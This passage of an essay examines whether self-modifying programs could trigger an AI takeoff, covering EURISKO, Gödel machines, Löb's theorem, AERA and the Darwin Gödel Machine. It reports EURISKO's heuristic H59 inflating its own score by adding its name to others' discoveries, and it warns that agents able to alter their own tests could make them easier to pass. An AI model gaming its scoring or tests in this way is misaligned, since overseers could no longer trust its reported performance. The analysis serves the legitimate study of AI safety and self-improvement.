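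EURISKO deleted the new version and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One was never to change "and" to "or" in the conditions of a heuristic. Another was never to generalise the quick test. Most of these rules were too broad, so EURISKO followed each only some of the time and recorded how well it worked. The rule about "and" and "or" survived, as did a variant of the one about quick tests.

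### The Traveller fleets

EURISKO's most famous success was in Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules filled more than a hundred pages. A ship had about 50 features, with perhaps ten possible values each, so a single ship had something like 10^50 possible designs. Lenat typed in 146 units that described the game, plus a starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO then changed fleets, simulated battles between them, and tried to turn the differences between winners and losers into design rules.

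The game's designers had used their own computer model to work out that about twenty huge ships were best, and most players agreed. EURISKO ended up with 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In a typical battle at the 1981 national tournament, the numbers went like this:

| Exchanges of fire | EURISKO's ships | Opponent's ships |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 20 |
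| 1 | 81 | 15 |
| 2 | 70 | 11 |
| 4 | 46 | 1 |
| 5 | Not given | 0 |

EURISKO's fleet won all six rounds, though nobody connected with the program had played the game before. Most opponents gave up before the end.

Some of EURISKO's ideas came from accidents. In one simulated battle, the only survivor on the losing side was a tiny unarmed lifeboat that nothing could hit. EURISKO made such a boat a standard part of its fleets and found a strange ship that could destroy one, in case an opponent had the same idea.

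Other ideas exploited loopholes in the rules. When a shot hit a ship's crew, the rules reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them crews of 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat accepted that hardly any of this applied to real navies. He thought EURISKO's lack of common sense had helped, since human players assumed that what worked in a real war would work in the game.

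The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to remove these loopholes, which made many of EURISKO's designs useless. But EURISKO still had a general heuristic that the best choice is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme. This heuristic quickly led to a ship with practically no defences, which played a key part in the new fleet. Most of the fleet's other ships were fast and unarmoured, the opposite of the year before, and EURISKO won again. This is the clearest case of a heuristic from one round of work making the next easier, although both rounds concerned the same game.

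### How much of the credit was Lenat's

The fleet designs took about 1,300 hours of computing on Xerox 1100 machines. Lenat went through the results after roughly every 12 hours of computing, or about a hundred times in all. He deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded ones he understood and liked. He credited 60 per cent of the win to himself and 40 per cent to EURISKO, and thought neither could have won alone.

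These percentages are only Lenat's impression, and people have since argued about what they leave out. In EURISKO's favour, it came up with all the unusual designs and recognised the importance of most of them. The game's own designers had missed these ideas even with a computer's help. But Lenat had chosen a game that suited his methods and described it in a form EURISKO could use. In the 1981 final, he also persuaded his opponent to surrender by explaining how the unhittable boat could force an endless stalemate.

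The morning inspections matter most for the question of takeoff. Lenat said that some of the rules he corrected would have wasted enormous amounts of time before EURISKO found the errors. So he was supplying part of the program's judgement about which changes would be useful later. Measuring how much would require running EURISKO with and without the inspections, and Lenat reported no such comparison.

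### Mathematics, circuits and animals

EURISKO's results in mathematics are a better test, because Lenat gave figures. He started it with about 200 mathematical concepts. He had also worked with two other AI researchers, Woody Bledsoe and Herbert Simon, to condense most of AM's 243 heuristics into 50. EURISKO then ran for about 500 hours:

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| New concepts considered | About 1,000 |
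| Judged interesting by EURISKO, and later by a person | 200 |
| Valuable new heuristics among these | 11 |
| Useful new types of slot among these | 7 |

One of the new heuristics was that a program that will use the inverse of a function even once should usually look for a fast way to compute that inverse. EURISKO had found that multiplying numbers was quick but finding all the ways to factorise a number was slow. Lenat thought EURISKO would have run better with this rule from the start.

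But none of the new heuristics was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory, which was the kind AM had lacked. Lenat suggested this was because mathematicians had already found everything easy to reach, or because he had organised the mathematical knowledge too rigidly. EURISKO spent about half its time repeating AM's discoveries and defining other useful concepts, and a quarter on concepts that Lenat called awful. Its success rate was still slightly better than AM's.

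EURISKO did well at designing three-dimensional computer chips, where it had no human experts to compete with. It found a small device that could perform two basic logical operations at once. But this took more than ten thousand hours of computing, and only about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting. James Gibbons, a Stanford engineer, had also advised Lenat to use larger building blocks than he had first chosen.

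In a simulation of evolution, animals improved quickly when EURISKO's heuristics guided their mutations, but hardly improved when the mutations were random. If two changes tended to occur together in successful animals, EURISKO made that combination more likely. One animal got thicker fur, more fat, a whiter coat and smaller ears in a single generation. Lenat gave no figures for the difference in speed, but this comparison at least tested what the heuristics contributed.

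### What happened when EURISKO changed itself

One of EURISKO's first new heuristics, H59, soon had a score of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat could not see why it scored so high until he watched it closely. Whenever EURISKO made a promising conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so its score rose for work that other rules had done.

This was hard to prevent because the heuristics could change any part of EURISKO's code, including whatever safeguards Lenat added. He eventually created a small protected section that the rest of the program couldn't modify, which meant EURISKO could no longer rewrite all of itself. EURISKO showed that a program that scores its own rules can appear to be improving rapidly when it has only found a flaw in the scoring.

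Another rule classed all machine-written heuristics as terrible and directed EURISKO to delete them. EURISKO happened to apply the rule to itself early on and deleted it, which solved the problem.

EURISKO also tried to improve its own LISP code. In LISP, EQUAL checks whether two structures have the same contents, while the faster EQ checks whether they are the same object in memory. EURISKO found that it could often replace EQUAL with EQ. This occasionally made its code faster but usually introduced bugs, because two separate lists with identical contents pass EQUAL but fail EQ. At one point it learned to overwrite parts of LISP's basic symbols, which destroyed the environment it was running in.

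The results were worst in the control code, which decided what EURISKO did next. Lenat had made this code editable so that EURISKO could improve it, but he reported that its changes always led to bugs. He blamed the program's limited knowledge of programming and of how learning works. Successful changes here would have been the most likely to make every later improvement easier. The editable code still had other uses, such as letting EURISKO detect when a supposedly quick test was taking too long.

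### Why short programs survive editing

Lenat eventually decided that AM's success had depended on a lucky match between LISP and mathematics. If AM replaced "set" with "list" in its test for sets of sets, it got:

(lambda (s) (and (list? s) (every list? s)))

This is a sensible new concept, a list of lists. Many mathematical ideas are only a line or two long in LISP, so a small random change to one of them often produces another. *Discovery Systems* (Haase 1986) reports that AM's first definition of multiplication was one such change away from what it started with, and its definition of divisors was five changes away. An exhaustive search would have found both, but it would not have shown which of its results were worth keeping.

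Heuristics don't have this advantage. Lenat illustrated the problem with rules for cleaning up chemical spills. Three of them recommend lime, one each for sulphuric, acetic and hydrochloric acid. If the lime runs out, a program might replace "lime" with "lye" in all three rules, since both neutralise acids. This works for acetic and hydrochloric acid. But lime also turns sulphuric acid into a solid that settles out, and lye does not, so the new rule for sulphuric acid is bad. The program couldn't detect this from the text of the rules.

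Length made matters worse. The heuristics that Lenat first tried to improve in this way each had an "if" part and a "then" part, which were often more than a page of LISP each. Suppose that changing one line of a program has a 5 per cent chance of clashing with each of the other lines. The chance that a change clashes with nothing is:

0.95^(n − 1), for a program of n lines

For 3 lines this is about 90 per cent, and for 60 lines about 5 per cent.

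Lenat solved this by dividing each heuristic among dozens of smaller slots. For example, many heuristics ended by printing a message, so he created a slot just for final messages and moved that code into it. Other slots held quick tests of relevance, conjectures to make, or new concepts to define. The average amount of code in a slot fell from about 60 lines to 3, and EURISKO's changes began to produce good heuristics much more often. The slot names also helped, because each identified the kind of code that belonged in its slot, so a change was likely to be at least the right kind of code.

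This was the most important improvement in EURISKO's history, and Lenat did most of the work over about six years. EURISKO later learned to add slots by itself. When the chip designs had too many entries under "parts", it divided that slot into separate slots for gates, doped regions and so on. Lenat reported that it created, on average, one new type of slot for every seven heuristics it found.

The need for new slots suggests that returns can diminish even when ideas haven't run out. AM built new concepts out of old ones, so their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and changes to them worked less and less often. Each success made the next one harder, until somebody found a shorter notation. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind program from 2025, has less of this problem because it uses language models to suggest changes to code.

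### The dispute over AM

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that AI researchers had a habit of building large, impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, which gave others nothing solid to build on. They used Lenat's AM as an example, and found its techniques obscure despite its impressive performance.

AM moved from sets to numbers using CANONIZE, which Haase found could only recognise a few simple ways of altering a list, such as reordering its elements or changing them. The result was a row of Ts, and Lenat, rather than AM, saw that this could stand for a number. AM's discovery of numbers would have been remarkable if CANONIZE had been a general method for finding the essence of a relationship.

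Lenat agreed with Ritchie and Hanna's general complaint about AI research, but wished they had chosen somebody else's program. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown conceded that finding new heuristics had proved much harder than Lenat expected. They offered the match between LISP and mathematics as the missing explanation, and asked where the meaning of a program's discoveries really lies. The match answers part of the criticism, since it explains both why AM worked and why it stopped. It also makes AM less impressive, because much of what looked like the power of the heuristics came from a programming language that people had designed with mathematics in mind.

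The computer scientist Tom Dietterich counted AM as a success for its novel behaviour but a failure of method, because nobody had done follow-up studies to find out what caused its successes and failures. Haase took nearly the opposite view, that Lenat was unusual among AI researchers in going back to a famous program to work out what had gone wrong. However, Lenat based his explanation on experience with his own programs, and he admitted that testing it on those same programs was circular.

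### Rules that can use their own results

Haase thought Lenat and Brown's explanation was correct but incomplete. A good match between the language and the subject can get a program started, but to keep going, the program must also produce concepts that its own rules can work on, a property Haase called closure.

A program might have a rule that, whenever two classes share members, defines the shared members as a new class. Some even numbers are perfect squares, so the rule defines the class of even squares. The rule can then be applied to this new class, for example to define even squares above 100, so the program never runs out of classes to combine.

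CANONIZE did not meet this condition. It took lists whose elements could differ and produced lists whose elements were all the same. Reordering (T, T, T) or swapping its elements changes nothing, so CANONIZE could find nothing more. AM used it only once, for the step from sets to numbers, and Haase argued that it could not have worked again.

Haase wrote his own program, CYRANO, to avoid this problem. Its version of CANONIZE puts all lists of the same size into one class, so that the number five is the class of all lists with five elements. CYRANO can then sort these classes into larger ones. It could, for instance, group numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 12, as on a clock. Haase hoped CYRANO would make discoveries like this, but as of 1987 it had not done so.

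Closure is necessary for continued self-improvement, but it also makes the number of possible combinations grow very quickly, and almost all of them will be useless. A program with 100 concepts and one way to combine any two of them has 10,000 possible combinations. It stops there if it can use only its original concepts, but if it can combine the results as well, the next round has about 100 million possibilities, and the one after that about 10,000 trillion.

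CYRANO threw out some bad ideas by testing them on random examples. If a way of sorting things produced huge classes that overlapped a lot, it was not very informative. Beyond that, Haase could only speculate about how to choose among so many possibilities. He expected any such program to get worse at searching as its vocabulary grew, unless it could also improve the way it searched. EURISKO could not solve this problem, since its attempts to change its own control code had all failed.

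### What rebuilding the programs adds

Haase's first version of CYRANO followed Lenat's published descriptions closely and reproduced about half of AM's reported performance, so AM's results probably did not come mainly from Lenat's guidance while the program ran. CYRANO may have fallen short because AM contained important details that Lenat did not describe. Haase may also have stopped too soon, since he was more interested in building a better program.

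Lenat did not release EURISKO's source code during his lifetime. In 2023, after he died, programmers found copies of AM and EURISKO in a public archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory. Anyone can now look up what a heuristic did, which largely answers Ritchie and Hanna's complaint. But the code cannot show how Lenat's daily decisions affected the Traveller fleets. Only new runs, with nobody removing the bad rules, could show how well EURISKO would have done on its own.

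### Why EURISKO ran out of steam

In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky wrote that EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. He found it striking, though not surprising, that a program with such complete access to its own rules had stalled because its improvements did not lead to enough further improvements. He thought EURISKO made its changes either by something like evolution or by following simple procedures, and lacked the abstract understanding that lets people skip most of the bad options. On this view, a program with that understanding might behave very differently.

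Hanson pointed out that Lenat himself blamed a lack of knowledge and had started Cyc for that reason. Hanson argued that anyone who admires EURISKO so much should take its author's opinion seriously.

The details of EURISKO's failures fit Yudkowsky's reading slightly better. More facts about the world would have helped with the chemical spills, where the program needed information about why each rule worked. But it is hard to see how they would have helped EURISKO edit its control code, which required understanding what its own programs were for. Nearly all the facts relevant to that task were already in the computer. The two explanations overlap, though, because understanding programs is also a kind of knowledge. Neither reading gives much support to the idea that a single missing insight was holding EURISKO back. Lenat did find an important insight, the use of many small slots, and it improved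 EURISKO without starting a takeoff.

### Whether the gains grew

For EURISKO to take off, r (the size of each gain relative to the last) would have had to stay at 1 or above, but Lenat didn't publish the figures needed to calculate it. The mathematical results do suggest what he should have seen if the gains were growing. EURISKO began with 50 heuristics for mathematics and found 11 more in about 500 hours. If its rate of discovery had been proportional to the number of heuristics it had, the next 500 hours should have produced:

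11 × 61/50 ≈ 13

The next 500 hours should have produced about 16, but Lenat reported no such result. The new heuristics were useful, but did not include the powerful rules about numbers needed for further progress.

In the Traveller game, the gains lasted longer because general rules from 1981 still worked in 1982. But Lenat kept correcting the program, and new rules from the organisers gave it new loopholes to find. EURISKO also did best in fields that were new to it and to everyone else. Lenat thought every field has some easy discoveries, so moving to a new one would have made the program look productive again even if it was not getting better at making discoveries.

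This evidence suggests that the gain per round fell within each field and recovered mainly when Lenat introduced a new field, supplied a better representation or identified bad rules. EURISKO's own improvements slowed the decline but did not reverse it.

Faster computers would not have done much to reduce EURISKO's dependence on Lenat. On a machine a thousand times as fast, the 1,300 hours of fleet design would take 78 minutes, but Lenat would have had to inspect the heuristics every 43 seconds to give the same amount of help. Either his inspections would have slowed the run, or EURISKO would have had to work with less supervision than it had ever had.

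EURISKO never came close to a takeoff. It could not enter a new field until somebody described that field in units and provided a simulation in which to test ideas. It could not learn anything that the simulation left out. Lenat pointed out that a program experimenting in a simulation of Newton's physics might rediscover Newton's laws but would never discover Einstein's.

EURISKO was safe because it was bad at improving the parts of itself that mattered most, not because Lenat had taken precautions against a takeoff. He protected part of the code only after H59 had inflated its own score, and he did it to keep the scores accurate. He also could not have known how quickly the gains would shrink, since nobody had built a program like it before.

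## Whether a program can prove that its rewrites are improvements

EURISKO judged most changes to its own rules by trying them out, and its changes to its control code always led to bugs. A program could avoid this by proving that a change is an improvement before making it. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes such a program. A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its code, including the part that looks for rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. It is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed how formal statements can refer to themselves.

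The machine starts with two programs that run side by side. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary problem solver. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe:

- how each instruction changes the contents of the hardware
- what instructions and outputs cost, and which inputs count as rewards
- what the designers know about the environment
- arithmetic, probability and other standard mathematics
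- the machine's own starting code
- the goal, usually the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life

Code can contain a full description of itself. For example, programmers can write a program that prints its own text.

The searcher tries short programs called proof techniques, each of which builds a proof line by line. Each line is an axiom, a consequence of earlier lines, or a record of what part of the memory currently contains. The instructions allow no other kind of line, so a proof can't contain an invalid step. When a proof establishes that a rewrite is an improvement, the machine runs the rewrite.

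### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Slightly simplified, the machine has to prove this about a rewrite:

u(s, switch = 1) > u(s, switch = 0)

s is the current state of the machine and its surroundings, and u is the expected reward from then on. Setting the switch to 1 runs the rewrite now, and leaving it at 0 continues the search.

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem states that, if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes is worth more than waiting for the searcher to find another. The proof is short because the value of continuing to search already includes everything the searcher might find later. Suppose one rewrite would raise the expected reward from 100 to 110 but delete the searcher, and another minute of searching would turn up a rewrite worth 115. Continuing to search is then worth nearly 115, so a machine with true axioms can't prove that the first rewrite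 is worth more.

The theorem sets no limit on how long the search takes. Schmidhuber's searcher gives each proof technique a share of the running time that shrinks as the technique gets longer. In a language with ten instructions, a technique 20 instructions long gets about one step in 10^20. At a billion steps a second, the machine needs roughly 3,200 years to run one of its steps. Schmidhuber proves that this search is as fast as the best technique up to a constant factor, which is about 10^20 in this example.

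The machine may also never rewrite itself. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the claim that a rewrite is useful may be one of them. Other proofs may exist but take longer to find than the machine has left. Schmidhuber replies that if nobody can prove a rewrite useful, people can't do much either. But people often improve programs without proving anything. McDermott's team, for example, rewrote XCON without a proof that the new version would be better.

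### Two rewrites of the houseplant adviser

Suppose the houseplant adviser runs on a Gödel machine and scores a point for each answer. It has a million seconds left and an endless queue of questions. Its engine checks every fact twice, so an answer takes two seconds. The connection to its customers can carry at most one answer a second. The searcher finds a rewrite that takes a tenth of a second to install and halves the time per answer by removing the second check. Finding any other rewrite would take at least another second.

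| Choice | Most points possible |
|---|---|
| Never rewrite the engine | 500,000 |
| Search for another second, then install the best possible rewrite at once | 999,999.5 |
| Install this rewrite now | 999,999.9 |

All these numbers follow from axioms about the code, hardware, connection and score, so the machine can prove, without any information about plants, that it should switch now.

Now suppose the adviser scores a point only when a plant recovers, and the rewrite adds the missing question about light to rule 1. The question adds a tenth of a second to each one-second answer, so the adviser gets through about 91 per cent as many plants with yellow leaves and wet soil. In return, it saves the ones whose real problem is darkness. If these are a share d of the total, and the adviser saves every plant it diagnoses correctly, the rewrite is an improvement when:

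1/1.1 > 1 − d, which means that d > 1/11, or about 9 per cent

The code contains no information about how many people keep their plants in dark rooms. The axioms are consistent with both 5 per cent and 20 per cent, so the machine cannot prove either that the rewrite would help or that it would do harm.

The machine's designers could add an axiom that every value of d is equally likely. The old rule would then save half the plants on average, and the machine could prove that the new rule has a higher expected score. But if d is really 5 per cent, the rewrite makes the adviser worse, because the new version saves 91 plants in the time the old one took to save 95.

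The machine might instead prove that asking some owners about light before deciding is worthwhile. Schmidhuber allows for such experiments, and later proofs can use their results. The machine would then learn from observation, as other programs do, and its proofs would depend on the assumption that future customers resemble past ones.

The easiest improvements to prove are therefore those that make a program do the same thing faster, and these tend to run out quickly. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) suggests that a compiler processing its own code would gain perhaps 20 per cent the first time, 3 per cent the second, and soon nothing.

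### Löb's theorem and the trustworthy successor

Some rewrites change how the machine evaluates later rewrites. A faster proof searcher, for example, is useful only if the rewrites it finds are improvements. It is hard to see how the machine could prove this without first proving that its future proofs will be correct. A theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 is an obstacle to proving that.

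Write □P for "the system can prove P". Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove □P → P, then it can prove P. So it can show that its proofs of P are reliable only when it can already prove P. The argument has four steps:

1. Construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if the system can prove L, then P", or L ↔ (□L → P).
2. If the system can prove L, it can prove □L → P. It can also prove □L, by checking its proof of L, and these two together give P. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □P.
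3. If the system can also prove □P → P, it can combine the two to get □L → P, which is equivalent to L.
4. The system has now proved L, so it can prove □L, and therefore P.

A system that could prove all its own proofs reliable could thus prove anything, including that 2 + 2 = 5.

Imagine a program that is about to replace itself with a faster one based on the same axioms. The new program will take an action only after proving that the action is safe. The old program therefore needs to prove that every action with a proof of safety is in fact safe. By Löb's theorem, it can do this only for actions it can already prove safe. But the new program is useful largely because it will find actions that the old one has not examined. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a self-modifying machine can't even establish that its reasoning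 was sound before the change.

### Partial remedies

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 paper on "tiling agents". *Seeking Collaborators* explains that a set of properties "tiles" if a program will never modify itself to change them, as long as the program and its successor both have them.

One remedy in the 2013 paper is to arrange sets of axioms in levels. Level 1 adds to level 0 the axiom that everything level 0 proves is true, level 2 does the same for level 1, and so on. A program at level 5 can approve a successor at level 4, but after five replacements there are no levels left. A program that will rewrite itself a thousand times therefore has to start at level 1,000 or above. Its designers could just as easily start it at level one billion, but each version would still have slightly weaker axioms than the one before. A refinement called parametric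 polymorphism replaces the level with an unspecified number, so that every version can use the same code.

*Working through a small tiling result* gives a simple example in which a bot decides whether to accept some chocolate and whether to accept another bot as its successor. Its designers want it and all later successors to take the chocolate. If the bot accepts a successor only after proving that every bot in every chain beginning with that successor would take the chocolate, it can't accept even an exact copy of itself. It would first have to prove that its own proofs are reliable.

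The essay gets around this by changing the definition of a good bot:

X is good if X takes the chocolate and, for every Y that X accepts, □(Y is good)

The new bot accepts Y whenever □(Y is good), meaning that Y is provably good. Its second condition becomes "if □(Y is good), then □(Y is good)", which is trivially true, so the bot can accept its own copy. But it rejects a harmless bot that accepts successors after proving only that a proof of their goodness exists. It also can't prove that its successors will actually take the chocolate, because it would again have to trust its own proofs.

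Other remedies limit the program's freedom or accept less certainty. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent if they include self-referential sentences, and proposes two weaker logics that stay consistent. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong noted that the obstacle doesn't apply to programs that reason with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, built on this by sketching conditions under which programs that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. One of their assumptions is that the program can predict its own later choices exactly. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* finds that any error in these predictions carries over to the final result,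 so the error has to shrink as the program learns.

I doubt the Löbian obstacle would do much to prevent a takeoff. A program that only tests its successors, or assumes that its axioms are sound, can keep rewriting itself. It would lack a proof that its goals will survive the changes, which is more a problem for safety than for speed.

### From proofs to experiments

Schmidhuber and Bas Steunebrink, a colleague at his Swiss laboratory, later returned to the problem of building a Gödel machine. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that a feasible version "remained elusive" until agents based on language models arrived. The best-known of these agents dropped the requirement of proof, the main point of the original design. Yampolskiy had concluded in 2015 that searching all programs for one that is provably better was impractical.

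Schmidhuber's own programs from the 1990s already relied on testing. His "success-story algorithm" periodically undid any self-modification that had not led to faster rewards since it was made. Because the algorithm measured long-term results, a change could get credit for making later changes more useful. The programs learned a complex task with only partial information about their surroundings. Schmidhuber still considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory.

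AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, was the most ambitious attempt to grow a program from a small seed. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes how it started with a small amount of hand-written code, then built models of its environment and its own operation, constantly adding components and removing those that performed badly. Its designers made its structure readable to AERA so that it could analyse and rewrite itself. They barred it from rewriting the part that managed its motivations, because it might otherwise have escaped the limits they had set.

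A prototype of AERA learned to hold a live conversation with people, using more than one channel of communication, by watching others do it and without hand-written rules for dialogue. This is a much richer task than inventing number concepts or designing imaginary fleets. But its designers expected only a best effort, not optimal behaviour, and let it use ready-made components for jobs such as speech recognition. They called the steady accumulation of useful models recursive self-improvement. Yampolskiy discussed their ideas two years later but wrote that no working software of that kind was known to exist. The demonstration shows that AERA could learn a difficult task, but one task is little evidence of whether its learning sped up.

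### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept the idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaced proofs with tests. Their program is a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the Python code that controls how the model works. It can change the code but not the model. It starts with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files, and improves them as follows:

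1. Choose an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those that score well and have few offspring.
2. Have it examine the records of its own test results and propose a new feature.
3. Have it add the feature to its own code.
4. Test the new agent, and put it in the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench, a test based on real Python projects, up from 20 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also tried the improved agents under conditions they had not evolved for:

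| Test | Original agent | Improved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, after evolving on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, after evolving on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The gains therefore extended beyond one test, though some of them seem to have depended on the model or the benchmark. Useful changes included editing a few lines instead of replacing a whole file, and making several attempts at a problem before choosing the best.

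In a comparison run, the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents never modified others, and progress began well but soon tapered off. This comparison is better evidence of recursive self-improvement than anything from EURISKO, because it separates the effect of improved agents from that of more rounds of search. In another comparison, the program always edited its latest version, and one bad change could hold back later progress. The archive avoided this problem. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their parents, and a program that kept only immediate improvements would have rejected both.

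One run of the method took about two weeks, or roughly four hours per new agent, and the result fell short of the best closed-source systems of the time. People also set the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, and the method could not change them. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, two related systems, the earlier Gödel Agent and the later Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure that makes the changes, and have made gains in more than one field.

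Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's test score poorly predicts how much its descendants will improve. An agent that scores 40 might have no descendant that scores above 42, while one that scores 35 might have a descendant that scores 55. They therefore drew on the biological idea of a clade, an ancestor and all its descendants. The University of Cambridge's *Who Evaluates the Evaluator* (2026) extends this work with a system that improves its tests along with its agents, because a fixed test becomes less informative as agents get better. But a program that can influence its own tests could also make them easier to pass, much as H59 inflated its score in EURISKO.

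### What complete self-knowledge would add

Ren and colleagues describe the Gödel machine as the theoretical upper limit of self-improvement. Its axioms cover every line of its code and every instruction of its hardware, so it has all the symbolic self-knowledge a seed AI could need. Whether a Gödel machine could produce a sudden takeoff depends mainly on how quickly the proofs of improvement get harder.

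Suppose the searcher needs a year to find its first rewrite, and each rewrite doubles its speed. If every proof takes the same number of steps to find, the next rewrites take six months, three months and so on, and the whole infinite series fits into two years. Anyone measuring the machine's performance during the first year would see no change. But in a language with ten instructions, a proof technique that is one instruction longer takes ten times as many steps to find. If each rewrite needs a proof technique one instruction longer than the last, the second rewrite takes 5 years, the third 25 and the fourth 125.

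Schmidhuber's searcher can spend half its time extending techniques that worked before, so it might have to find only the added instructions each time. The fast case therefore remains possible in principle. Nobody has run such a machine long enough to find out, but the slow case seems more likely because the simplest speed-ups usually come first. AI systems that are good at writing proofs would make the search take less computation, but they could not prove facts about dark rooms from axioms that leave those facts out.

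The Darwin Gödel Machine made progress without axioms about its hardware or proof that any change would help, and nobody could interpret the weights of the model that proposed the changes. EURISKO also had access to its own code, but it had no comparable source of good guesses about what to change. A purely symbolic seed AI would also need such a source, and the only one built into the Gödel machine is a search that could take thousands of years.

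## Whether symbolic methods have advanced in jumps

People have been improving symbolic programs since the 1950s, though no such program has kept improving itself for long. If one missing idea could suddenly make a symbolic program far more capable, the progress people have made so far should include some large jumps.

### The dispute over the size of innovations

Hanson and Christiano both expect large jumps to be rare. Hanson, who compares minds to cities, expects progress to come from many small improvements. Christiano argues that a weaker version of a useful technology nearly always comes first. A program that could do a year of an engineer's work would be very valuable, but one that could do a week of it would already sell, so somebody would probably build that first. The stronger program would then replace something only a little worse.

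Yudkowsky replies that a smooth trend in one measure can hide a jump in the outcome that matters. Suppose a program writes proofs of 100 steps, and a single wrong step ruins a proof. If its reliability per step rises from 90 to 95, 99 and then 99.9 per cent, the share of proofs it gets right rises from about 1 in 38,000 to 0.6 per cent, 37 per cent and then 90 per cent. Someone who counted only correct proofs would see almost no progress and then a leap. Someone who measured reliability per step could have predicted the leap, but only if they knew in advance to measure it.

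The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, fits both views. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that aircraft had been getting faster and flying further for 16 years, but their speed didn't count towards the Atlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles, when all that progress counted at once. The 1919 plane averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, a discontinuity of 351 years. If the Wright brothers' first plane had had the range in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

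In some extreme cases in mathematics, a single paper has cut the computation a problem needs by twenty orders of magnitude. People who expect gradual progress reply that such papers tend to appear before anyone cares much about the problem.

### How often technologies have jumped

Grace's post summarises a survey by AI Impacts, which looked for discontinuities in 38 trends from about 21 areas of technology. With its usual thresholds of ten and a hundred years, AI Impacts found:

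| Kind of discontinuity | Number found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years or more | 88 | 20 |
| A hundred years or more | 39 | 15 |
| Ten years or more, and robust | 20 | 16 |
| A hundred years or more, and robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 large and robust jumps. They include an Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile. None was software. The survey covered chess programs and image recognition, but found no jump of even ten years in either. AlexNet, the neural network that drew many researchers to learned systems in 2012, didn't meet that threshold, although the earlier data on image recognition covered only two years.

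AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so these figures are closer to an upper bound than to an average. They imply about one large, robust jump per trend every thousand years, or a 1 per cent chance per decade. This rate is rough because some of the trends include long ancient periods with hardly any data.

In a later online discussion, a forecaster who had reviewed about 50 technologies judged that roughly a quarter had plausibly seen a big jump. Others disputed some cases, including the transistor. They also pointed out that a jump somewhere in a technology's history is far more likely than one at a particular moment. If a technology has a 24 per cent chance of a big jump over 200 years, the chance in any one decade is about 1.4 per cent.

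Some of the jumps in the survey began a faster trend. The highest temperature at which any known material could superconduct (carry electricity without resistance) rose by about 0.4 degrees a year until the late 1980s, then by 5.7 degrees a year after physicists discovered a new family of ceramics. A lasting change like this would matter more for a takeoff than a one-time jump.

### Chess programs

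Chess has some of the longest records in symbolic AI. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked at the Elo ratings, which measure playing strength, of the best programs from 1984 to 2018. It found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. The most notable jump, in 2008, equalled four years of progress. Part of it came from faster test computers, which the Swedish rating association introduced just as a strong new program, Rybka 3, took the lead.

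*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that chess programs had gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades. Its noisy data suggested that faster computers were responsible for about half of this gain. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) studied programs from 1957 to 2019 and attributed much more of the improvement to hardware. In its data, each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a rating 242 points higher, and computing power explained 88 per cent of the variation in ratings.

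Thompson and colleagues' method probably overstates hardware's contribution, because newer programs tended to have both faster machines and better code. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* tested the effect of hardware directly by running the same version of Stockfish, a leading chess program, with different amounts of computing power. The 2013 version gained 189 points from eight times as much computing power, which was 30 to 50 per cent of its gap to the 2021 version. In a similar test, Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, gained 274 points from about 200 times as much computing power, which closed only 23 per cent of its gap to a recent Stockfish. The relationship that Thompson and colleagues found would predict a gain of about 550 points.

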